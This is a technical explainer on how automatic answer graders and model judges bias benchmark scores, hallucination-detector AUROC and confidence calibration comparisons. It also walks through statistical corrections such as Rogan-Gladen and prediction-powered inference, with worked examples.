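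| Grader | False rejection (s) | False acceptance (l) | Score at 70% true accuracy | Measured gap for a true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 12.8% | 1.7 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 25.5% | 2.7 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 51.9% | 6.6 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 71.1% | 4.5 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 68.1% | 5.2 |
| Five-point judge | 0.161 | 0.071 | 60.9% | 7.7 |
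| Judge with marks from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 60.0% | 7.7 |
| Binary judge | 0.198 | 0.027 | 57.0% | 7.8 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 66.5% | 8.5 |

Some of these graders score responses from 0 to 1 instead of marking them right or wrong. For these graders, the second column shows how far the average score of correct responses falls below 1, and the third shows the average score of wrong responses. BEM's rates would be different with a pass mark of 0.5.

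The same model could therefore score 13% or 71%, depending on the grading method. BEM comes closest to the true 70%, but only because its errors nearly cancel out. Out of 100 responses, it takes a total of 10.7 marks from the 70 correct ones and gives 11.9 to the 30 wrong ones. The binary judge takes 13.9 marks from the correct responses and gives only 0.8 to the wrong ones, so its score is 13 points too low.

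BEM's score is accurate for a model whose true accuracy is near 70%, but not for other models. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 58%, and one with 90% would score 80%, so BEM shrinks a gap of 50 points to 23. The binary judge would give the same two models 34% and 72%. The binary judge is therefore better for comparing models, although it is worse for estimating the accuracy of a model near 70%. It shrinks the gap less, and smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from random variation between samples of questions.

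#### How far to trust the comparison

Feng and colleagues had a stake in the result, since they built the winning grader, FactForm, and developed it partly on other EVOUNA responses. To limit favourable choices, they fixed their criteria before drawing the sample and scored every response before anyone labelled it. But FactForm's lead in the average of the two error rates depends on the model behind it. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek, FactForm's average error was 7.1%, compared with 5.0% to 5.1% for the three reference-only judges, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison counts only responses that all four graders scored. Terra had declined to score many of the harder responses under the judges' prompts, so the remaining ones were easier.

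The false rejection rates are also higher than they would be on the whole of EVOUNA, because half the responses in the sample are marked incorrect, while EVOUNA's annotators accepted about 78% of responses in the full collection. The annotators rejected roughly 22% of the true responses in the sample, but only about 8% in the full collection if their labels are as reliable there. Graders that follow the references would also reject a smaller share of true responses in the full collection, so the projected scores for exact match, containment and the reference-only judges are probably too low for ordinary quiz questions.

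A grading method can also be too lenient on one sample and too strict on another. BEM is mainly too lenient here, but in Kamalloo and colleagues' study it scored every system lower than people did, by 7.6 points on average. Most systems in that study gave short answers, and BEM marked each answer as a pass or a fail. An error rate from one study is therefore a poor basis for correcting scores in another.

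### When containment would accept more errors than it makes by rejecting

Containment was mainly too strict in both Feng and colleagues' sample and Wang and colleagues' study. In Feng and colleagues' sample, it rejected 28.4% of the correct responses and accepted 5.8% of the wrong ones. The equivalent figures for Natural Questions in Wang and colleagues' study work out at about 20% and 4%, but these include exact-match grades for FiD.

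The same pattern appears in a small test with recent models. Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from three sets, and people judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones. Containment rejected 19 of the correct answers (17%) and accepted 2 of the incorrect ones (8%). The 8% is based on only 26 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%. The prompt told both models to give only a concise answer, which left little room for hedging or extra names.

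Even if neither error rate changes, false acceptances outnumber false rejections when the true accuracy is below l/(l + s). This threshold is 17% with the rates from the EVOUNA sample and 32% with those from the recent models. Containment would therefore overstate a model's accuracy on a benchmark so hard that the model gets only 10% of the questions right.

Longer responses also shift the balance because they are more likely to include the exact words of the reference. Fewer correct responses fail, but more wrong ones pass. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% and the false rejection rate falls to 10%. False acceptances would then outnumber false rejections if containment accepted more than 23% of the wrong responses. A model that names three candidates for every question could easily exceed that rate.

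Responses that offered several candidates without choosing one barely affected Feng and colleagues' results. They made up about 2% of the weighted sample, and people judged 69% of them correct. Containment can be far too lenient when the prompt supplies the answer, as it was in Tran's experiments with Mistral-7B. Neither those experiments nor the test with concise answers measures how often current models hedge or list candidates when they write freely, so a benchmark that allows long replies needs its own sample of human judgments.

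### TruthfulQA, which also stores false answers

The graders described so far decide whether a response gives a particular fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question comes with lists of true and false reference answers and a source.

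A response counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether responses were informative. The best model in their original tests was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Requiring responses to be informative as well as truthful thus lowered the model's score by 37 points and the person's by 7.

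#### A judge trained for one benchmark

People graded all the free-text answers behind the paper's main results. Lin and colleagues also offered a cheaper substitute, GPT-judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they fine-tuned to label answers as true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had labelled.

GPT-judge learned from examples that each contained a question, an answer and a label, so unlike BEM, it doesn't compare a response with a list of references. Because the questions came from the benchmark itself, GPT-judge's results don't carry over to other question sets.

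GPT-judge agreed with people 90% to 96% of the time on models whose answers were not in its training data. An error rate of 4% to 10% matters little when the best model scores 58% and the human 94%, but much more when two models near the top are a few points apart. The range doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so nobody can use it to correct a score. The models in that test date from 2021 or earlier, and a judge trained on their short answers may do worse on the longer, more qualified replies of current systems.

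The reference answers add uncertainty too. One outside reader disagreed with them on 7 of 100 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers from the person who provided the human score as false. They suspect both people made some mistakes because time was short.

#### Overlap with the true and false lists

Grading by word overlap needs no training. Alves and Vermeersch's method finds the stored answer closest to the response by token F1 and accepts the response if that answer is on the true list.

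The method has difficulty with misconceptions because the true answer is often a denial of the false one. Suppose the true reference is "The mirror will shatter" and the false one is "You will have seven years of bad luck". The response "You will not have seven years of bad luck" is true, but its token F1 is 0.94 against the false reference and 0.17 against the true one, so the program would mark it false. Adding that denial to the list of true references would fix this case, but the problem would recur with other unlisted wordings.

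#### Multiple choice and its shortcuts

A multiple-choice version avoids the need to grade free text. Lin and colleagues computed how likely the model was to produce each stored answer. With T as the total likelihood of the true answers and F as that of the false ones, the score for a question is

T / (T + F)

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format measures which of the stored answers a model assigns a higher probability, and the model might write something else if asked for its own answer. In the 2021 paper, both this format and the human-graded written answers showed the main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The human graders are therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

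Stored answer options can also reveal which one is correct. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model knows which beliefs are misconceptions.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that has two options per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. With several options, a model can sometimes pick the one that looks different from the rest, and having only two removes that clue. Models scored very similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on this shortcut. Evans and colleagues still recommend the new version because future models might. Having two options also raises the score from random guessing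 to 50%, so 60% on the new version is a weak result.

Memorised answers can raise scores in any format, because even a perfect grader would count them as correct. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws and found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Across the benchmarks, models tended to score higher on items that were online, presumably because they had seen them in training.

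TruthfulQA is still used, but its scores no longer separate truthfulness from general ability as they did in 2021, when larger models did worse. Evans and colleagues discuss a correlation between general capabilities and TruthfulQA scores in later models. A model's score could now rise because it repeats fewer misconceptions, is better at multiple-choice tests or has seen the questions before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need free-text answers, new questions about misconceptions and a grader tested on current models.

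## How does the grader distort tests of hallucination detectors and confidence scores?

A hallucination detector should give higher scores to responses that are more likely to be wrong, while a confidence score should be higher for responses that are more likely to be right. To test either one, researchers have a model answer questions from a set such as TriviaQA, use a grader to label each response correct or wrong, and check how well the scores separate the two groups. The grader's mistakes can therefore make a detector or confidence score look better or worse than it is.

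Many detectors estimate how unsure the model was. A model gives each token it writes a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. A low value suggests doubt. Perplexity instead uses the average log probability per token. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which compares several answers to the same question. It groups answers that entail each other and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups, as minus the sum of p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy of the three wordings is 0.94, but the entropy of the two meanings is 0.33.

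### AUROC, and how a grader can change it

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same statistic as the AUC in the tests of CAP. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the scores, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

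The table has six illustrative responses to six questions, each with a two-word reference answer. The correct responses contain the reference, and the wrong ones share no words with it. One detector counts the words in the response, and the other produces a score between 0 and 1.

| Response | Word count | Other detector | True label | ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | Correct | Correct |
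| B | 3 | 0.35 | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 4 | 0.40 | Correct | Correct |
| D | 12 | 0.20 | Correct | Wrong |
| E | 13 | 0.80 | Wrong | Wrong |
| F | 14 | 0.30 | Correct | Wrong |

With the true labels, the four correct and two wrong responses form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The word count is lower for the correct response in four of these pairs, so its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The other detector orders seven pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.88.

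ROUGE-L rejects D and F because they are too long to reach its pass mark. Its two passes and four failures also make eight pairs, but now the word count orders seven of them correctly (an AUROC of 0.88) and the other detector only five (0.63). The useless detector now ranks above the good one, although neither detector's scores changed. The word count did well because it and ROUGE-L both penalise length.

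### Errors that keep the ranking and errors that change it

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when grading errors do this kind of damage. Let u be the share of accepted responses that are really correct, v the share of rejected responses that are really wrong, and A the detector's true AUROC. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

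measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1)(A − 0.5)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.7, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.68 and 0.62. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still scores higher. The order holds for any number of detectors as long as u + v is above 1, apart from chance variation in small samples.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula, A(1 − 2f) + f, for the measured value when labels flip at random with probability f. The two formulas agree when half of the responses are correct. On less balanced sets, random errors pull the measured value closer to 0.5. If 90% of the responses are correct and a tenth of the labels flip, the measured value's distance from 0.5 is only about 49% of the true distance, while the second formula gives 80%.

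The protection disappears when the grader's errors are related to the detector's scores. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to reject correct responses that the detector marks as uncertain, and too low if it tends to reject those marked as certain. The AUROC error then differs between detectors, which can change their ranking, and a larger sample doesn't correct it.

Response length can easily create such a relation. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token response has a probability of 0.81 and a 12-token response 0.28, so a detector that uses the product treats the longer response as far less certain. Kuhn and colleagues discussed dividing the log-probability by length to remove this effect, but noted that longer answers may really be more uncertain when the aim is to match a short reference, as on TriviaQA. A detector that relies on this predicts whether a response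 will match the reference, not whether it is true.

Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another, less obvious shared cause, because they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn against using the same language model as judge and as part of the detector, because both may make the same mistakes.

The level of detail could have a similar effect. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", but the reference gives only the year. When the model answered again, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Semantic entropy treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. An exact-match grader would reject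 the full date, so it would count this false alarm as a success for the detector.

### The length effect in published tests

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the choice of grader changes the scores of existing hallucination detectors. The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer more than 11,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each response twice, once using ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as a model judge, and counted refusals as hallucinations. The table gives the AUROCs on Natural Questions when the prompt contained no sample answers.

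| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| Length of the response | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

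Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how varied the model's internal representations are, either across several answers or within one.

The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score as a detector with Mistral, from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with the judge. That percentage divides the fall of 0.268 by the lower score. Divided by the starting score, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage is adjusted for the 0.5 that an uninformative detector scores. Perplexity was 0.352 above that level with ROUGE-L and 0.084 above it with the judge, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

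The accuracy figures help explain why Mistral's results changed so much. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of its responses to Natural Questions and the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four-fifths of the responses that the judge considered correct. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often gave longer ones. A test with these labels mostly measures whether a detector can pick out the few responses short enough to pass, and response length alone identifies them better than any of the six detectors.

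For Llama, replacing ROUGE-L with the judge lowers the average AUROC over the three question sets for Eigenscore (0.763 to 0.686) and eRank (0.765 to 0.638). It raises the average slightly for perplexity (0.715 to 0.725) and semantic entropy (0.751 to 0.760), and more for length-normalised entropy (0.547 to 0.617). ROUGE-L can therefore make a detector look worse as well as better.

Sample answers in the prompt reduced the differences, probably because the responses then looked more like the references. With five samples, Llama's perplexity averaged 0.78 under either grader, but Mistral's still fell from 0.777 to 0.635.

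#### Does length predict errors at all?

Responses that the judge labels wrong also tend to be longer, so length may carry some real information about correctness. The researchers tried three length measures: the length of one response, the mean length of ten, and how much the ten lengths varied. They conclude that such measures can rival or beat semantic entropy, though their results support "rival" better than "beat". Across two models, three question sets and two kinds of prompt, the best length measure scored higher than semantic entropy in one of the 12 comparisons and tied in another. It matched or beat several other detectors.

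Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. They tested eight detectors with seven graders on four models and four question sets, changing only the grader between tests. Length came close to the better detectors when the grader used word overlap or compared numerical representations of the texts, but it ranked last when the grader was a model judge or AlignScore, a model trained to compare the meaning of two texts. Their prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which may have made the responses more uniform in length and so made length less informative. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* could also have a length bias, which would make some of length's apparent usefulness there an artefact too.

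Some detectors seem to depend heavily on response length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Perplexity's was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so Mistral's longer responses tended to have lower perplexity. That fits poorly with perplexity's high AUROC for Mistral (0.852), since ROUGE-L mostly fails long responses. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, even for detectors that did no better than guessing. The researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that would otherwise have fallen below 0.5. If so, the 0.852 would mean that low perplexity indicated a failed response, when the detector is supposed to treat high perplexity as the warning sign.

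In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's responses without adding any facts. On Natural Questions, AUROC measured with ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA and from 0.842 to 0.948 on *SQuAD*. This may be because repetition lowers ROUGE-L scores until only the shortest responses are labelled correct, and those are easy to separate from the rest. For example, "The scorer was Wout Weghorst" has five words and scores 0.57 against the two-word reference. Written three times, it has 15 words, scores 0.24 and fails. The paper doesn't name the detector. The starting values match those for perplexity on two of the question sets but not on *SQuAD*, where perplexity scored 0.516 in the main results.

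#### How good is the judge?

The lower AUROCs are more accurate only if the judge's labels are more accurate than ROUGE-L's. The researchers had three people grade 200 of Mistral's responses to Natural Questions, selected to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Here precision is the share of responses the grader marked as hallucinations that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of responses people considered wrong that the grader marked as hallucinations.

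| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 |

In this sample, people accepted about 60% of the responses that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations. When discussing these results, the researchers call ROUGE's precision high and criticise it for missing hallucinations. But their table and abstract show that it catches nearly all hallucinations and wrongly flags many correct responses.

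The judge is better, but people also accepted 26% of the responses that it marked as hallucinations. The two graders must have agreed on many of the 200 responses, although an appendix describes all of them as conflicts. If the graders had disagreed on every response, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1, not 1.91. The sample still overrepresents conflicts, so the judge is probably more accurate on ordinary responses. But conflicts also produce the gap between the two AUROCs. The fall from 0.852 to 0.584 compares two imperfect graders, and perplexity's AUROC with human labels could lie outside that range.

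Santilli and colleagues provide separate evidence for model judges. Four people labelled each of 450 responses, and their labels agreed most closely with AlignScore and a prompted judge. The annotators compared the responses with the references and were told not to use their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether the references are correct.

#### Where the pass mark came from

*The Illusion of Progress* attributes the 0.3 pass mark for ROUGE-L to the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. But Santilli and colleagues, in their survey of earlier methods, list that paper as using token F1 with a pass mark of 0.3, along with a model judge. They list ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.5 for the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy. The 2023 and 2024 papers share three authors and are easy to confuse.

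Grading with a model judge lowers some of semantic entropy's scores but doesn't remove its lead over other detectors. Farquhar and colleagues, who compared their automatic grades with human ones, reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy averaged 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral when a model judge graded the answers, the highest of the six detectors for both models.

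### Choosing a grader that suits the detector

Researchers have no common standard for grading answers in these tests. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 11 earlier papers that tested detectors on question answering. Five used ROUGE, five used a model judge, and one used only token F1. A researcher can therefore try several graders and report results from the one that favors a new method.

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much choosing a favourable grader could help a detector. They counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three, first using the average result over several judges as their standard, then using the grader most favourable to each detector.

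| Detector | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the response | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

All but one of the 14 gained. The experiment shows what selective reporting could achieve, but not that anyone has done it. An honest researcher who happens to use an unusual grader could get the same flattering result.

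Using a single model judge also adds some random error to the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with one judge, a detector's AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is as large as many of the differences between detectors. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several combinations of judge and prompt and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

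As Feng and colleagues point out, averaging can't remove errors that the judges share, such as those caused by incomplete references.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest testing detectors on tasks where a program can check the result exactly, such as code that must pass a set of tests. This avoids the grading problem, but a detector that recognises faulty code may still miss factual errors, such as a wrong date.

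### When grading errors change which confidence score looks best

AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence scores match how often responses are correct. Responses with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct about 90% of the time, but halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged. The Brier score does measure this match, using the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to one correct and one wrong response, its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41. With a confidence of 0.5 for both, it would be 0.25.

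Developers use such scores to choose between confidence rules, which turn a model's signals into a probability. One rule uses the model's stated probability. Others adjust it with a curve fitted to labelled responses, either a smooth S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a series of rising steps (isotonic regression). The simplest rule gives every response the same probability.

Feng and colleagues derived exactly how grading errors affect this choice. Suppose two rules give a response the confidences p and q, people label it y, and the grader labels it g. With the human label, the first rule's squared error minus the second's is

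(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q)

With the grader's label, g replaces y. Subtracting the human version from the grader's version cancels the squares and leaves −2(p − q)(g − y). Let D be the first rule's Brier score minus the second's, so that a negative D favours the first rule. Averaging over n responses gives

D(grader) − D(human) = −(2/n) × the sum of (p − q)(g − y)

Each grading error therefore shifts the comparison between the two rules in proportion to the gap between their confidences, and has no effect when the confidences are equal. A false rejection favours the rule with the lower confidence, and a false acceptance favours the rule with the higher confidence.

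In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, exact match rejected a correct answer. The model had given the answer a confidence of 1.00, and an adjusted rule gave it 0.72. With the human label, the squared errors are 0 for the model's own confidence and 0.078 for the adjusted rule. With the exact-match label, they are 1 and 0.518. The exact-match label therefore shifts the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the adjusted rule, which is twice the 0.28 difference between the two confidences.

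#### The pilot and the follow-up

To see whether this changes decisions, Feng and colleagues returned to their small test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B on three question sets, in which the models had also stated how likely each answer was to be correct. They used only exact-match labels to fit the adjusted rules on 107 questions and to pick the best rule for each model and question set on another 48. They chose an adjusted rule in four of the six cases and a constant in the other two. They fixed these choices before anyone labelled the responses to the 90 test questions.

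On the 141 test responses that people could judge correct or incorrect, exact-match labels made the chosen rules look 0.239 better than the model's stated confidence. With human labels, the rules were 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Both comparisons used the same responses and confidences.

Exact match wrongly rejected 48 of these answers and made no other errors. Those rejections caused the reversal, moving the comparison by 0.342. By the identity, the chosen rules must have given those 48 answers a confidence about 0.50 lower, on average, than the model did. The adjusted rules predicted whether an answer would match the reference, and exact match accepted fewer than half of the answers although more than four-fifths were correct.

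If a system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, using the chosen rules instead of the stated confidence would have withheld 81 more of the 115 correct answers and 11 more wrong ones. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both approaches accepted the same number of answers, the chosen rules let through 17 wrong answers, while the stated confidence let through 11.

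Containment wrongly rejected far fewer of the same answers. But when Feng and colleagues used it to rank the four rules on a larger set of pilot answers, an isotonic rule still came first. With each of their three reference-only judges, the stated confidence came first, as it did with human labels.

The evidence from new questions is weaker. In a follow-up with 255 questions, the rule chosen with exact match was again worse according to human labels, but only by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval excludes zero only if the 32 abstentions count as failures. Each of the eight established graders, including the reference-only judges, led to the choice of an adjusted rule over the stated confidence, but these choices were at most 0.017 worse.

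In a third test, Qwen3-8B rated the 998 EVOUNA responses, which other systems had written. Adjusting its stated confidence helped here. With human labels, the Platt rule had a Brier score of 0.208 and the isotonic rule 0.210, while the stated confidence and the constant both scored about 0.25. Grading with exact match or token F1 led to choosing the constant, which was 0.042 worse than the Platt rule. Grading with containment, BEM, PEDANTS or any of the three judges led to choosing the isotonic rule, which was 0.002 worse.

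## How can a benchmark measure and correct its grader's errors?

To measure a grader's error rates, people have to label some of the responses it graded. These annotators need a written standard that defines correctness as either agreement with the reference or truth. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, which could influence their own. Comparing their labels with the grader's gives the rates of false rejection (s) and false acceptance (l).

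A grader's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its errors raise or lower the score. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 responses, and two graders each agree with them on 90. If one grader's ten errors are all false rejections and the other's are all false acceptances, the first gives a score of 60% and the second gives 80%.

The number of wrong responses in the sample limits how precisely an audit can measure l, the false acceptance rate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a sample of 300 labeled responses includes only about 30 wrong ones, and a grader that accepts none of them could still have a false acceptance rate of up to about 12%. Sampling more of the responses the grader rejected would find more wrong ones, but it would also make false rejections look more common than they are unless the calculation adjusts for the sampling.

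### Sampling the disagreements

Feng and colleagues audited FactForm, their grader that consults Wikipedia. They graded all 998 EVOUNA responses, sealed the scores, and then had people label 400 of the responses. These were all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-only judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. The disagreements show most clearly which grader is better, and a purely random sample of 400 would have included only about 67 of them.

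The disagreements make up 17% of the full set but 42% of the labelled sample, so a simple average would give them too much influence. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. Every disagreement was selected, so each counts once, while the other responses each had a 233 in 831 chance and count about 3.6 times.

Suppose a grader misjudges 50 of the 167 disagreements and 7 of the 233 others. The unweighted error rate is 57/400, or 14%. With weights, the 7 errors count as 25, and the rate is 75/998, or 7.5%. Weighting had about as large an effect on the real results. FactForm's balanced error, the average of s and l, is 0.146 without the weights and 0.077 with them.

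Two annotators labelled every response, recorded a source for each label and were told not to use language models. They reported spending 670 and 415 minutes, or between one and two minutes per response. Their kappa was only 0.50 on the responses where graders disagreed, so people also find these responses hard to agree on. A third person settled the 44 disputed labels. FactForm's balanced error would have been 0.101 if every dispute had been settled in favour of one annotator and 0.085 if settled in favour of the other, so an audit's error rates depend partly on who does the labelling.

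Automated stress tests can complement an audit, but their pass rates don't estimate s and l because the tests use altered responses. People also need to check the tests. When Dev and colleagues had software rewrite 16 records of AI agents' behaviour so that the behaviour broke the rules, reviewers had to edit 14 of the rewrites.

### Correcting the measured score

Once s and l are known, the formula for the measured score can be solved for the true accuracy. Collecting the terms in a gives

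m = l + a(1 − s − l)

Subtracting l from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives

a = (m − l) / (1 − s − l)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if s + l is below 1, meaning that the grader accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones.

With containment's error rates in Feng and colleagues' sample (s = 0.284 and l = 0.058), a measured score of 51.9% is corrected to (0.519 − 0.058)/0.658, or 70%. Because the 51.9% was itself projected from an accuracy of 70% using these error rates, this result checks the algebra but not the rates.

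Dividing by 1 − s − l also enlarges any random error in the measured score. The factor is about 1.3 for the binary judge, 1.5 for containment and 5.9 for exact match. The error rates add uncertainty of their own because they come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources in one formula for the variance of the corrected score:

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² l(1 − l)/w + a² s(1 − s)/c] / (1 − s − l)²

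Here n is the number of graded responses, and c and w are the numbers that people labelled correct and wrong. The table applies the formula to a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions, with 272 responses labelled correct and 112 labelled wrong, as in Feng and colleagues' audit. For simplicity, it treats the labelled responses as a plain random sample.

| Grader | 95% margin if s and l were known exactly | 95% margin with s and l estimated |
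|---|---|---|
| Binary judge | ±4.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| Containment | ±4.7 points | ±7.7 points |
| Exact match | ±12.3 points | ±22.7 points |

A corrected exact-match score is almost useless here. Even the corrected judge score has a wider margin of error than human labels alone, which would give ±4.6 points with 384 labels on the model's own responses.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correction beats using the human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and the supply of graded responses is unlimited, both rates must be below about 15% for a model with 50% accuracy, and below about 13% for one with 70%. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

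The correction worked as intended on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates from a tenth of the human votes and tested the correction on the rest, 100 times for each of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

### When the error rates differ between models

The main danger in correcting scores is applying the grader's error rates on one model's responses to another model's. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, but one is terse and the other wordy, and the grader's error rates differ between them.

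| Model | s | l | Measured score | Corrected with its own rates | Corrected with the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.10 | 0.02 | 63.6% | 70% | 64.5% |
| Wordy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 72.5% | 70% | 75.5% |

The grader's errors create an 8.9-point gap between two equally accurate models. Correcting both scores with the average error rates widens the gap to 10.9 points, because the correction divides by 1 − s − l (here 0.815). Removing the gap requires correcting each model's score with that model's own error rates.

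Real graders can vary this much in accuracy, as Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 judge did between terse answers and Bing Chat's long ones. A benchmark therefore needs labels for each model, and new labels when a model's response style changes, for example because of a new prompt.

### Prediction-powered inference

If a benchmark has to label each model's responses anyway, it can measure the grader's average error directly instead of estimating s and l. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general method from 2023 for combining a few reliable labels with many model predictions, takes this approach. The corrected score is the grader's score on all the responses minus its mean error on the labelled ones, where a false acceptance counts as +1 and a false rejection as −1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the labelled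 responses come from the same population as the rest.

PPI++, a refinement, controls how much the grader's scores count:

estimate = human score on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's score on the other responses − grader's score on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. PPI++ picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor grader gets little weight.

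Suppose a judge accepts 55% of a model's responses to 2,000 questions. People label the model's responses to another 200 questions of the same kind and accept 140, or 70%. The judge wrongly rejects 28 of those 200 responses and wrongly accepts 2, so it accepts 114, or 57%. Its mean error is (2 − 28)/200, or −13 points, so PPI gives 55 + 13 = 68%. The best λ here is about 0.6, which gives 70 + 0.6 × (55 − 57) = 68.8%.

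| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 55.0% | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels only | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 67.4% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | 68.0% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 68.8% | ±4.7 points |

The raw score is the furthest from the others. It also has the narrowest margin, because that margin covers only the choice of questions and ignores the judge's mistakes. PPI++ makes the best use of the 200 labels. The benchmark would need about 370 labels to get a margin of 4.7 points with human labels alone.

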